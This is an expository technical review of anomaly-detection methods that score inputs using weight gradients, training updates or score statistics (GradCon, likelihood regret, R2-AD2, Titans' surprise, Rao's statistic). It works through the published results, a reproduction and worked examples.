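The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. At each training step, the program computes the reconstruction error $\mathcal{L}$ and backpropagates it to get $g_i$. It then compares $g_i$ with the running average and forms the full loss, $\mathcal{L} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}$, with $\alpha = 0.03$. It updates the weights only after this, using the gradient of the full loss. A version for VAEs adds the latent loss. Kwon and colleagues keep $\alpha$ small so that the alignment term doesn't stop the network from learning to reconstruct.

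The anomaly score for a new input is

$$\mathcal{L} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}, \qquad \beta = 4\alpha = 0.12,$$

and a high score means novel. Suppose two images both have a reconstruction error of 0.02. If the average cosine is 0.75 for one and 0.10 for the other, their scores are −0.07 and 0.008, so the second looks more novel. Multiplying either gradient by ten would leave both scores unchanged, because a cosine ignores length. GradCon scores the direction of the gradient, not its magnitude, and its results are no test of the claim that novel inputs produce larger gradients.

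Ordinary training would not produce this alignment. In the linear autoencoder with four training points, the individual gradients at the minimum were (0, −3) for two points and (0, 3) for the other two. Their cosines with any fixed reference direction average to zero, so half of the normal inputs would look anomalous unless that direction were perpendicular to all four gradients. The extra term in the loss pushes the network towards weights where the gradients of normal images point in similar directions.

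Under plain gradient descent, the running average of past gradients is proportional to the initial weights minus the current weights. An update on an input with a high cosine would therefore move the weights further in the direction that training has already moved them. This holds only approximately for GradCon, because it uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight.

Kwon and colleagues justify GradCon with the Fisher kernel, which compares two inputs through their score vectors, the gradients of the model's log-likelihood with respect to its parameters. The kernel multiplies one score vector by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix and then by the other score vector. Kwon and colleagues treat the result as a distance that should be larger between training data and anomalies than between training data and normal test data. But the kernel is an inner product, which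 is larger for vectors that point the same way. GradCon omits the matrix and treats a high cosine as a sign of normal data, whereas the derivation implies that a high value indicates an anomaly. The derivation therefore gives little support to the anomaly score, which has to be judged by its experimental results.

### CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The most informative comparison uses a convolutional autoencoder on one-class CIFAR-10, trained with and without the alignment term. The network trained without the term has an average AUROC of 0.564 when scored by reconstruction error. The network trained with it has an average AUROC of 0.554 when scored by reconstruction error and 0.661 by gradient loss. In a VAE, the gradient loss reaches 0.647, while the best ordinary score, the latent loss, reaches 0.583.

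Cars, trucks and frogs account for about four fifths of the gradient loss's average improvement over reconstruction error. Reconstruction error scores 0.353 when cars are the normal class, which means that a network trained on cars usually reconstructs other images better than it reconstructs cars. The gradient loss raises the score to 0.619 for cars, from 0.390 to 0.709 for trucks, and from 0.495 to 0.683 for frogs. It is slightly worse than reconstruction error for birds, cats and dogs.

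Those figures show that alignment training combined with a direction score beats reconstruction error on CIFAR-10. Kwon and colleagues report no gradient score, by size or by direction, for the network trained without alignment, so the figures can't separate the effect of the training from that of the score. An AUROC of 0.661 is also modest in absolute terms. In their supplement, 76.5% of the test images fall where the histograms of gradient loss for normal and novel images overlap, compared with 88.9% for reconstruction error.

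The full GradCon score adds the reconstruction error and reaches 0.664. The next-best method, OCGAN, reaches 0.657 by training an autoencoder against adversarial networks so that its codes decode only into normal-looking images. According to the supplement, GradCon beats OCGAN only if the scoring weight $\beta$ is at least about 1.67 times the training weight $\alpha$, so it would lose its lead if it used the same weight for both. The exact choice of four times $\alpha$ matters less, because GradCon stayed ahead across a wide range of larger values.

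On MNIST, GradCon scores 0.973, while OCGAN and another rival both score 0.975. On Fashion-MNIST, GradCon scores 0.934 and the runner-up 0.933. An autoencoder scored by reconstruction error gets 0.908 on Fashion-MNIST, well above the reconstruction classifier's 0.818. GradCon and its best rivals differ by only 0.002 and 0.001, so these two datasets hardly distinguish them. GradCon has a clearer advantage in size. Kwon and colleagues count 230,721 parameters in their network, and the three competitors they measured have 27 to 59 times as many.

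### Decoder layers and traffic signs

Kwon and colleagues used traffic-sign images from CURE-TSR, which has each distortion at five levels of severity. In the classifier experiment, gradients beat the second-best input by at least 0.187 in all five conditions except dirty lens. With GradCon, the gradient loss beat the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error by 0.089 for snow to 0.612 for rain, averaged over severity levels. *Characterizing Missing Information in Deep Networks Using Backpropagated Gradients* (Kwon, 2020), an earlier version of the GradCon work, reports an average gain of 0.361 on these signs.

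The gap of 0.612 on rain is due as much to a poor baseline as to the gradient. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so reconstruction error must have scored 0.388 or less, which means the autoencoder usually reconstructed rainy signs better than clear ones. One likely reason is that rain and similar effects reduce contrast and fine detail, which leaves less for the network to get wrong. Gradient direction is useful here because it can differ between two images even when both have a low error. For snow at the three lowest severity levels, however, the best score came from the aligned network's own reconstruction error, not its gradient loss.

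For three of the conditions, they scored each decoder layer separately, using the cosine from that layer alone.

| Condition | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.649 | 0.681 | 0.708 |
| Exposure | 0.859 | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.891 |
| Snow | 0.677 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.693 | 0.702 |

Kwon and colleagues argue from these figures that the last layer is well suited to detecting changes of condition. It does beat both middle layers in all three conditions, but the first layer beats it for dirty lens and exposure. On CIFAR-10, where the classes share most low-level features, they found that the first two layers contributed most. Averaging over all the layers gave the best result every time, so it is better supported than picking a layer by the kind of novelty.

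### The reproduction

An undated reproduction report on the site of Weights & Biases, which makes experiment-tracking software, describes two new runs of GradCon. The runs used the published code, with its dependencies repaired, and the published settings. Training took five to eight hours per dataset on four GPUs.

On CIFAR-10, the two runs averaged 0.616 and 0.621 instead of 0.664. Both averages are below OCGAN's published 0.657 but above the 0.564 that Kwon and colleagues report for reconstruction error. The score for trucks fell the most, from 0.678 to 0.451 and 0.529, and the score for cars also fell. These are two of the classes that produced most of GradCon's advantage over reconstruction error.

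On MNIST, the averages were 0.802 and 0.799 instead of 0.973. Six digits came within 0.03 of the published values, while the other four collapsed:

| Normal digit | Published | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.969 | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.472 | 0.471 |
| 7 | 0.979 | 0.663 | 0.633 |
| 9 | 0.973 | 0.577 | 0.582 |

The report suggests that a different random seed may explain the discrepancy, since Kwon and colleagues did not publish theirs. But the same four digits failed in both runs, by nearly the same amounts, so if the runs used different seeds, a systematic difference in code, data or training seems more likely. The writers contacted Kwon and colleagues but got no answer that settled the question.

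The plain autoencoder of Ghafourian and colleagues gets AUROCs of 0.943 on the digit 4 and 0.985 on the digit 6 with reconstruction error alone. The networks differ, so this comparison doesn't prove that the gradient loss lowered the reproduction's scores. The reproduction gives no AUROCs for reconstruction error, which would have shown whether its autoencoder had failed on those digits. Two informal runs can't refute the published figures, but they make GradCon's 0.007 lead over OCGAN hard to rely on.

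### Better scores from the forward pass

Goodge and colleagues trained an autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits and found that the normal level of reconstruction error differs between digits. An error of 0.06 is high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8, so a single threshold produces false alarms on some digits and misses on others. A detector can reduce this known weakness without computing a gradient.

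Their method, ARES, finds the ten training images whose codes are closest to a new input's code, then subtracts these neighbours' median reconstruction error from the input's own error. An image with an error of 0.10 gets 0.08 if its neighbours' median is 0.02, but only 0.01 if their median is 0.09. ARES then adds half of a second score, which is high when the input's code lies in a sparser region than the codes around it.

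ARES helps most when the normal data are varied. With nine digits as normal and the tenth as novel, it averaged 0.933, while the two autoencoder baselines averaged 0.841 and 0.800. With one normal digit, it scored 0.979. On Fashion-MNIST with one normal class, it scored 0.916, slightly below the better baseline. Goodge and colleagues also tested ARES on two sets of records from milling machines, where it scored 0.895 and 0.939. The best autoencoder baseline scores on those sets were 0.769 and 0.908.

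Ghafourian and colleagues use an even simpler addition. Their method, Toll, trains the autoencoder to keep its codes short as well as its errors small, and uses the same sum as its anomaly score:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\| + \beta\|z\| .$$

The gradient norm of the linear decoder without biases was the product of the same two lengths, $\|r\|\,\|z\|$. Adding the lengths instead catches novel inputs that the product misses. In the linear example, with $\beta = 1$ and the weights unchanged, the training point (3, 1) scores 4, while the novel inputs (0, 5) and (10, 0.5) score 5 and 10.5. The product gave (0, 5) a score of zero and also missed (100, 0), which the sum catches.

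In the MNIST experiments, the code-length term raised the average AUROC from 0.947 to 0.984, with the largest gain on the digit 8, from 0.829 to 0.973. On CIFAR-10, Toll averaged 0.696 over ten seeds. Ghafourian and colleagues also tested Toll on medical records of heart rhythms, where it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 60.0%, against 55.7% for the best rival. They chose the settings for all these experiments by performance on validation data. On the image sets, they appear to have held those data out before selecting the normal class, so the choice may have benefited from labelled anomalies.

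The next table puts the one-class averages side by side. The networks and data splits differ, so small gaps mean little.

| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, Ghafourian and colleagues | 0.947 | – | – |
| Two autoencoder baselines, Goodge and colleagues | 0.917, 0.970 | 0.776, 0.923 | – |
| Reconstruction error, Kwon and colleagues | – | – | 0.564 |
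| GradCon, Kwon and colleagues | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.664 |
| GradCon, the reproduction | 0.802, 0.799 | – | 0.616, 0.621 |
| ARES, Goodge and colleagues | 0.979 | 0.916 | – |
| Toll, Ghafourian and colleagues | 0.984 | – | 0.696 |

Toll beats GradCon's published averages on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 using the lengths of the reconstruction error and the code, which a forward pass already provides. Gradients may still contain useful information, because none of these studies added a gradient term to Toll. But any test of whether an autoencoder's weight gradient adds something new should use a baseline that includes both the error and the code.

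### Network traffic and pretrained features

Outside image benchmarks, a method called "gradient-based" may still detect anomalies by reconstruction error. *GEE* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2019) looks for attacks in internet traffic with a VAE trained on about six million data points, each containing 53 statistics on one source address over three minutes. It flags points with a high reconstruction error. Its AUROC averaged 0.947 over five kinds of attack on the test days, against 0.902 for an ordinary autoencoder.

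GEE uses gradients after it raises alarms, to explain them. Nguyen and colleagues compute the derivative of the VAE's training objective with respect to each of the 53 input statistics. They reason that an abnormal value would push the model to change to fit it. This is the usual intuition for weight gradients, but the derivative they take holds the weights fixed. An analyst can use a large derivative to identify a statistic that may have made the traffic look abnormal.

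They also average these input gradients over known examples of an attack to get a fingerprint, then score new traffic by how closely its normalised gradient matches. Fingerprints raise the average AUROC to 0.962, with the largest gain on spam, where it rises from 0.908 to 0.965. On botnets, fingerprints do worse than reconstruction error, perhaps because botnet traffic follows several patterns that an average blurs together. Since a fingerprint requires labelled examples of the attack, this result is evidence for recognising known attacks, not for detecting novelty.

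Two more recent autoencoder detectors also don't use weight gradients in their scores. *AutoGraphAD* (2025) represents network traffic as a graph. Its score is a weighted sum of the graph's feature reconstruction error, its structure reconstruction error, and a latent loss, and the user sets the weights. For images, *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reconstructs features from a network pretrained on other images, rather than pixels.

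The CIFAR-10 figures above also come from methods without pretraining. GradCon and Toll learn only from the few thousand training images of the normal class. Toll's 0.696 is the best average in the table, but it doesn't measure how well detectors can do with pretrained features, and neither result shows whether a weight gradient would still help such a detector.

The loss in the 2026 method would make a gradient-norm score harder to use. It passes each feature through a sigmoid before comparing it with its reconstruction, so that unusually large features have little influence on training. The gradient contains the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 for a reconstructed value of zero but only about 0.007 for a scaled value of 5. The sigmoid also caps the difference between a feature and its reconstruction at 1. Both effects would reduce the weight gradient for the large feature values that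 indicate an anomaly in this method.

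## Scoring an input by training on it

A detector can score an input by fine-tuning a copy of the trained network on it and then discarding the copy. The anomaly score can be the distance between the copy's weights before and after training, or the decrease in loss. Both scores take more computation than a single backward pass, and both depend on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

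### Likelihood regret

*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) scores an image by how much its likelihood under a variational autoencoder (VAE) rises when the VAE is trained on that image alone. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 tends to give photographed house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images, so likelihood alone has an AUROC of only 0.193 for detecting the house numbers.

A VAE cannot compute its log-likelihood exactly, so training raises a lower bound on it, $\mathcal{B}$. Let $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$ be the trained weights of the encoder and decoder. The likelihood regret of an image is

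$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\theta}\, \mathcal{B}(x; \theta, \phi^*) - \mathcal{B}(x; \theta^*, \phi^*),$$

and a high value means novel. In practice, the program estimates the image's log-likelihood, trains a copy of the encoder on that image for 100 steps of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0001, estimates the log-likelihood again and subtracts. The decoder stays fixed. A second version leaves the encoder's weights alone and adjusts the mean and standard deviation of the code directly, for 300 steps. It usually does slightly worse.

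The table gives AUROCs for the first version, plain likelihood, and a competing method that corrects the likelihood using the size of the image's PNG file.

| Training data | Novel data | Likelihood | File-size correction | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.946 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
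| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |

Likelihood regret isn't always the best score, but it is the only one of the three that never ranks an out-of-distribution dataset as more familiar than the training data. Its results on faces and scenes are weak, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to textures similar to those of CIFAR-10. Training on an image takes less than 0.3 seconds, about as long as one likelihood estimate, and the score also requires two such estimates.

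The name is slightly misleading, because the model's likelihood never changes. That likelihood depends only on the decoder and the standard normal distribution of codes, and both stay fixed. The bound equals the true log-likelihood minus a gap, which depends on how badly the encoder's code distribution fits the image. Subtracting the bound before training from the bound after it cancels the true log-likelihood, so the score is the amount by which the gap shrinks. A misleading likelihood therefore doesn't distort the score, but a novel image can get a low score if the encoder's code distribution already fits it well.

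The score is somewhat less effective with larger networks. Quadrupling the number of channels in each convolution layer lowers the AUROC on house numbers from 0.875 to 0.79. Xiao and colleagues observed that their large CIFAR-10 models overfitted the training images, which raises the regret of ordinary test images.

### Why the decoder stays fixed

When Xiao and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on each test image, the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 model fell to 0.195 on house numbers and 0.002 on noise. They explain that a trainable decoder can overfit any image, normal or novel, whereas the narrow code limits what training the encoder alone can achieve.

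If the model overfit every image equally well, though, the AUROC would be near 0.5. A value of 0.002 means that almost every CIFAR-10 image gained more likelihood than almost every noise image. Noise starts with a very low likelihood, so it has plenty to gain, but it probably has no pattern that the model can learn in a hundred small steps. House numbers start with a high likelihood and may have less to gain. Their AUROC of 0.195 is almost the same as the 0.193 from plain likelihood, which fits this explanation. When training can change all the weights, how much the loss falls depends on how easily the model can learn the input, and a novel input can be easy or hard to learn.

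### R2-AD2

*R2-AD2* (Schulze, Sperl and colleagues, 2022) also uses several gradients per input, but it doesn't train on the input. It trains an autoencoder on normal data and saves copies after 10, 15 and 20 passes through the data. For a new input, it computes the gradient of the reconstruction error in each copy. A recurrent network then reads the three complete gradients in sequence and outputs an anomaly score between 0 and 1, where 1 means anomalous. The score can therefore depend on how the input's gradient changes while the autoencoder learns normal data.

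The recurrent network needs both normal and anomalous examples. Schulze and colleagues hold back a quarter of the autoencoder's training data for the normal examples. For anomalies, they use up to 100 real ones and any number of artificial ones, drawn from a Gaussian distribution so wide that most fall outside the range of real data.

The first test of the method used ten datasets, including ones on card fraud, network attacks and mammography, as well as the two MNIST collections. In a second test, on seven of the datasets, some kinds of anomaly appeared only after training. The table shows mean AUROCs.

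| Method | Uses real anomalies | All kinds known | Some kinds new |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2-AD2 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DevNet | Yes | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| A³ | Yes | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Reconstruction error | No | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GradCon | No | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| DeepSAD | Yes | 0.74 | 0.69 |

R2-AD2's advantage over reconstruction error and GradCon is partly due to the labelled anomalies, which those two methods don't use. Its lead over DevNet, which does use them, could be chance (p = 0.38 in the first test). A³ is the closest comparison because it uses the same kind of artificial anomaly and a similar second network, but that network takes the autoencoder's hidden activations as input instead of its gradients. R2-AD2 had a higher average than A³, but A³ did better on both image datasets.

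Training with labelled anomalies can also make detection worse. On forest-cover records with new kinds of anomaly, R2-AD2 scored 0.64 and plain reconstruction error scored 0.76. On KDD, a set of network attacks, reconstruction error did best in both tests, and Schulze and colleagues suspect that the methods trained with labels overfitted to the labelled anomalies.

The same tests are an independent check on GradCon, which scored below plain reconstruction error on eight of the ten datasets. Its average cosine similarity may work better for images than for fraud or traffic records.

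R2-AD2's mean AUROC fell by 6% when it used one saved copy of the autoencoder instead of three, but two copies were enough to avoid the drop. The one-copy version also replaced the recurrent layers with ordinary ones, so the missing gradients may not explain the whole drop. The network receives every entry of each gradient, so the results do not show how much of the signal comes from the gradient's magnitude.

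### The first gradient, the distance and the loss removed

A model with one weight shows how the possible scores can disagree. Suppose the loss on an input is

$$\ell(w) = \tfrac{a}{2}(w - w^*)^2,$$

where $a$ is the curvature and $w^*$ is the weight that fits the input perfectly. If the weight starts at distance $d$ from $w^*$, the first gradient has size $ad$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta a$. After $k$ steps, the weight has moved by $d\,|1 - (1-\eta a)^k|$, and training has removed $\tfrac{a}{2}d^2\left(1 - (1-\eta a)^{2k}\right)$ of the loss.

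Input A has a steep loss with a nearby minimum ($a = 8$, $d = 0.5$). Input B has a shallow loss with a distant minimum ($a = 0.5$, $d = 3$). The learning rate is 0.1.

| Quantity | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | 4 | 1.5 | A |
| Distance after 1 step | 0.40 | 0.15 | A |
| Loss removed after 1 step | 0.96 | 0.22 | A |
| Distance after 5 steps | 0.50 | 0.68 | B |
| Loss removed after 5 steps | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
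| Distance after 100 steps | 0.50 | 2.98 | B |
| Loss removed after 100 steps | 1.00 | 2.25 | B |

After a few very small steps, the distance the weights move is proportional to the gradient norm and the drop in loss is proportional to its square, so both rank inputs in the same order as the gradient norm. After long training, the distance approaches the size of the required update, which is $d$ for a single weight, and the drop in loss approaches $g^2/(2a)$, where $g$ is the first gradient and $a$ is the curvature. Rao's score test, a classical statistical test, makes a similar correction for curvature without training.

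A learning rate that is too large can make the scores meaningless. At 0.3, each step on A overshoots the minimum by more than the last. After five steps the weight is 3.2 from its starting point, and the loss has risen from 1 to about 29. A now looks very novel when scored by distance. Its score by loss removed is negative, which makes it look more normal than an input the model already fits.

The distance the weights move also depends on the optimiser. Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small, so the distance after one step would hardly differ between inputs. Likelihood regret avoids this problem by scoring the gain in the bound instead, but an engineer still has to choose a step count and use it for every input.

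### Weight change as a curiosity reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Researchers in this field have used the same quantities to reward a program for learning. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) equates interestingness with learning progress, for example the number of bits saved in encoding the data, which corresponds to the loss removed. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) tested 14 candidate rewards, including the distance the weights travelled.

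In the simplest experiment, a program chooses at each step which of four signals to sample. One signal is constant, one drifts slowly, and two are noise around a fixed average. Each signal has its own learner with a single weight $w$, which moves towards the sample by a step size $\alpha$ times the error $\delta$. The program's reward is the size of this change, $\alpha|\delta|$. A good program should soon stop sampling the constant signal, leave the noisy ones once their averages have been learned, and then concentrate on the drifting one.

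With a fixed step size, the program kept choosing the noisy signals, because every random sample moved the weight. Linke and colleagues then added Autostep, a method that lowers a learner's step size when its errors keep changing sign. The weight then changed less on the noisy signals, and the program began to choose the drifting one more often. Rewarding weight change in this setup gave an average prediction error of 0.108, the lowest for any of the rewards, although two others came within 0.002. Rewarding the squared error gave 0.292.

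The experiment also compares weight change with the gradient norm. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient norm is $|\delta|$, which Linke and colleagues list among the rewards that performed poorly. Weight change differs from it only by the factor $\alpha$, so the adaptive step size must account for the improvement. A novelty detector can't easily use Autostep to adapt its step size, because Autostep needs a history of errors on the same signal and a detector has to judge an input the first time it appears.

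Linke and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using weight change. If a learner's belief about a quantity is a normal distribution with mean $w$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs before and after an update is $(\Delta w)^2/2\sigma^2$. The size of the weight change then measures how much the input changed the belief. This result requires the learner to update correctly, and a network with a fixed learning rate generally doesn't.

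Harmless inputs that are easy to learn cause a different error, false alarms. The constant signal produces large weight changes at first and none later, because the learner keeps its updates. A detector that restores its original weights after every input would raise an alarm for every picture from a new camera that adds a slight colour cast. Keeping the updates would stop these alarms, but it would eventually also stop alarms for a real fault that recurred.

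Linke and colleagues measured which signals the program sampled and how accurate its predictions became, so their experiments don't test novelty detection. They left out rewards based on visit counts, which they associate with novelty, because those rewards would make the program sample all the signals equally.

### Surprise in the memory of Titans

Some language models now use the weight gradient to decide what to remember while they read. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small network $M$ that keeps learning after the main model's training has ended. Two linear layers turn each token, a word or piece of a word, into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory learns to produce the value from the key. Its loss and update are

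$$\ell_t = \|M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t\|^2,$$
$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell_t, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t .$$

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" and claim that the larger it is, the more the input differs from past data. It is a gradient with respect to the memory's weights, since the update adds it to them, although they describe it as a gradient with respect to the input. The model computes the three factors from the current token. $\theta_t$ sets how strongly the token changes the memory, $\eta_t$ sets how much of the earlier surprise carries over, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much the memory forgets.

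The carry-over term keeps the memory from missing what follows a few surprising tokens, when the gradient can become very small. A novelty detector that used only the gradient would have the same weakness, flagging the start of an unusual passage and accepting the rest. Novelty here means difference from what the memory retains of the current text, not from the training data, so even a fact familiar from training can be surprising the first time it comes up in a document.

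For a memory with a single linear layer, the gradient norm is $2\|M k_t - v_t\|\,\|k_t\|$, the same product of error and input length as in the linear decoder. Behrouz and colleagues normalise the keys to a fixed length, so the norm is proportional to the prediction error, and surprise ranks inputs in the same order as the error from a forward pass. Deeper memories, which they found more effective, don't reduce to this formula.

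Their experiments cover language modelling, commonsense reasoning, finding facts hidden in long texts, DNA modelling and time-series forecasting. Good results on these tasks show that the update rule makes a useful memory, but they don't test whether surprise separates novel inputs from familiar ones. Follow-up work has also focused on the memory. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reimplements the model to settle details the original description left open, and includes an attention-free version to isolate the memory's contribution.

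*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tests storage and recall with memories of 10, 25 and 50 facts. The training loss converged in every case, but the model completed only 0 to 40% of the facts correctly and chose the right answer from a list in 45 to 85% of cases. A detector that keeps its updates could therefore give a repeated input a low score because the memory has fitted it, even if the system cannot recall it.

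## Correcting for parameter scale in generative models

A generative model can assign higher likelihood to novel images than to the images it was trained on. The score vector, which is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, avoids one cause of this problem. But its length depends on the arbitrary scale of the parameters, so several detectors divide the gradient by the model's sensitivity to each parameter. Networks are too large to compute this correction exactly, and the approximations perform better than simpler scores on some pairs of datasets and worse on others.

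### High likelihoods for novel images

Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that image models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Dauncey and colleagues reproduced this with Glow and with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They quote the original averages as 3.46 bits per pixel value for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for SVHN, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

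Dauncey's blog post about this work, *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows*, explains the effect with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 10,000 tosses is all heads. But about 99.99% of the sequences the coin produces have between 5,800 and 6,200 heads. The all-heads sequence is more likely than any one of these sequences, but it is only one sequence. In image models, simple, smooth pictures correspond to the all-heads sequence, and a picture of one constant colour gets the highest likelihood.

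Nalisnick and colleagues responded with the typicality test, which treats a likelihood as suspicious if it is either too low or too high. The anomaly score is

$$\left|\log p_\theta(x) - \bar{\ell}\,\right| ,$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-likelihood of normal data held out from training. This catches the all-heads sequence. It misses 6,000 heads followed by 4,000 tails, which has an entirely typical likelihood but an obvious pattern. Photographs of faces from CelebA cause the same problem for models trained on CIFAR-10. In the Glow experiment of Dauncey and colleagues, the typicality test had an AUROC of only 0.368 on them, so the faces tended to have more typical likelihoods than new CIFAR-10 images did.

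### Changing the colour coding

A likelihood for continuous data is a density, or probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a measurement $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no value looks more normal than another. Recording $t = x^2$ instead changes the density to $1/(2\sqrt{t})$. The same measurements $x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.9$ now have densities of 5 and 0.56.

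For any smooth, invertible recoding $t = T(x)$, the two log-densities differ by a volume term:

$$\log p_\theta^{T}(t) = \log p_\theta^{X}(x) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right| .$$

Images can be stored as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) or as hue, saturation and value (HSV). Dauncey and colleagues calculated the volume term for this change on 20 CIFAR-10 images and found shifts of 0.18 to 1.76 bits per pixel value. Recoding can therefore shift one familiar image by 1.58 bits more than another, which exceeds the 1.07-bit gap between the CIFAR-10 and SVHN averages. Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2021 that, given a perfect model of the data, a detector's decisions should not depend on the coding. Likelihood thresholds and the typicality test both violate this principle.

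The score vector satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. The volume term depends on the image and the recoding but not on the parameters $\theta$, so it vanishes when we differentiate with respect to $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta^{T}(t) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta^{X}(x) .$$

The same argument covers the lower bound that a VAE uses in place of its likelihood.

This result applies to one model expressed in two codings of the data. A network trained from scratch on HSV pixels would receive different input values and could learn a different distribution. Invariance also doesn't show that a score detects anything, since a detector that gave every input the same score would be invariant too.

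### Rao's score statistic

The length of the score vector also depends on an arbitrary choice, the scale of the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the score vector is (3, 1) for input A and (1, 2) for input B. The lengths are 3.16 and 2.24, so A looks more novel. Now store the second parameter at a tenth of its value and multiply it by 10 wherever the model uses it. The model still computes the same distribution, but the log-likelihood changes ten times as fast with the stored value. The score vectors become (3, 10) and (1, 20), with lengths 10.4 and 20.0, so B looks more novel. Rescaling the code caused the same problem in the linear autoencoder.

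The remedy is to measure each parameter's effect on the model's distribution. Write $g(x)$ for the score vector of an input $x$. The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of score vectors over samples $y$ from the model:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[g(y)\,g(y)^{\top}\right].$$

A small parameter change $\delta$ moves the model's distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$. A large diagonal entry therefore belongs to a parameter that affects the distribution strongly. Rao's score statistic, published in 1948, divides by this sensitivity:

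$$S(x) = g(x)^{\top} F^{-1} g(x).$$

If $F$ is the identity matrix before the rescaling, A has $S = 9 + 1 = 10$ and B has $S = 1 + 4 = 5$. Rescaling multiplies the second diagonal entry of $F$ by 100, so $S$ is still $9 + 100/100 = 10$ for A and $1 + 400/100 = 5$ for B.

For samples from the model itself, $S$ averages to the number of parameters. In classical theory, $S$ also follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal values, with one term per parameter. But the chi-squared result assumes a large sample, and a detector usually has one image and millions of parameters.

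The statistic also estimates how much retraining would improve the fit. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) starts from the improvement in fit when the best parameters for $N$ training images are replaced by the best parameters for those images plus the new one. Under a second-order approximation, the parameters change by about $F^{-1}g/N$ and the fit improves in proportion to $S$. Because $N$ is large, this change moves the model only slightly towards the new image and would not make it fit that image.

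Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, chose Rao's statistic because, unlike three related statistics they considered, it does not require refitting the model to the new input. Likelihood regret does part of this refitting for VAEs. For two of the three related statistics, they tried a few optimisation steps on each input, but the updates were too unstable to use.

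### A Gaussian with one or two kinds of parameter

A Gaussian model is simple enough to compute $S$ exactly. Let the data have $d$ dimensions, each with variance $v$, and let $q$ be the squared distance of an input from the mean $\mu$. If the mean is the only parameter, the score vector is $(x-\mu)/v$, the Fisher information matrix is the identity divided by $v$, and

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{q}{v}.$$

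An input exactly at the mean has $S_{\text{mean}} = 0$ and so looks normal, even though it is very atypical in high dimensions. With $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and $v = 1$, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 55 from the mean, although the model's density is highest at the mean.

Bergamin and colleagues use the case $v = 1$ to show that the statistic can fail even when the model is exactly right. Making the variance a parameter as well changes the result. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $v$ is $(q - dv)/2v^2$, and its Fisher information is $d/2v^2$, so the extra contribution is

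$$S_{\text{var}} = \frac{(q - dv)^2}{2dv^2}.$$

This averages to 1 for normal data. At the mean it equals $d/2$, or 1,536.

| Input | $S_{\text{mean}}$ | $S_{\text{var}}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over normal data | 3,072 | 1 | 3,073 |
| The mean itself | 0 | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| 10% farther from the mean than usual | 3,717 | 68 | 3,785 |

The total at the mean is only half its normal value, so a detector that flags large totals would miss the input even with the variance included. The anomaly is obvious only when the detector compares each contribution with its own normal range. It must also check for values that are too small, since an $S_{\text{mean}}$ of 0 is about 39 standard deviations below average.

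$S_{\text{var}}$ equals $2/d$ times the square of the typicality score, so it ranks inputs exactly as the typicality test does. Whether a gradient method includes the typicality test therefore depends on which parameters the model has.

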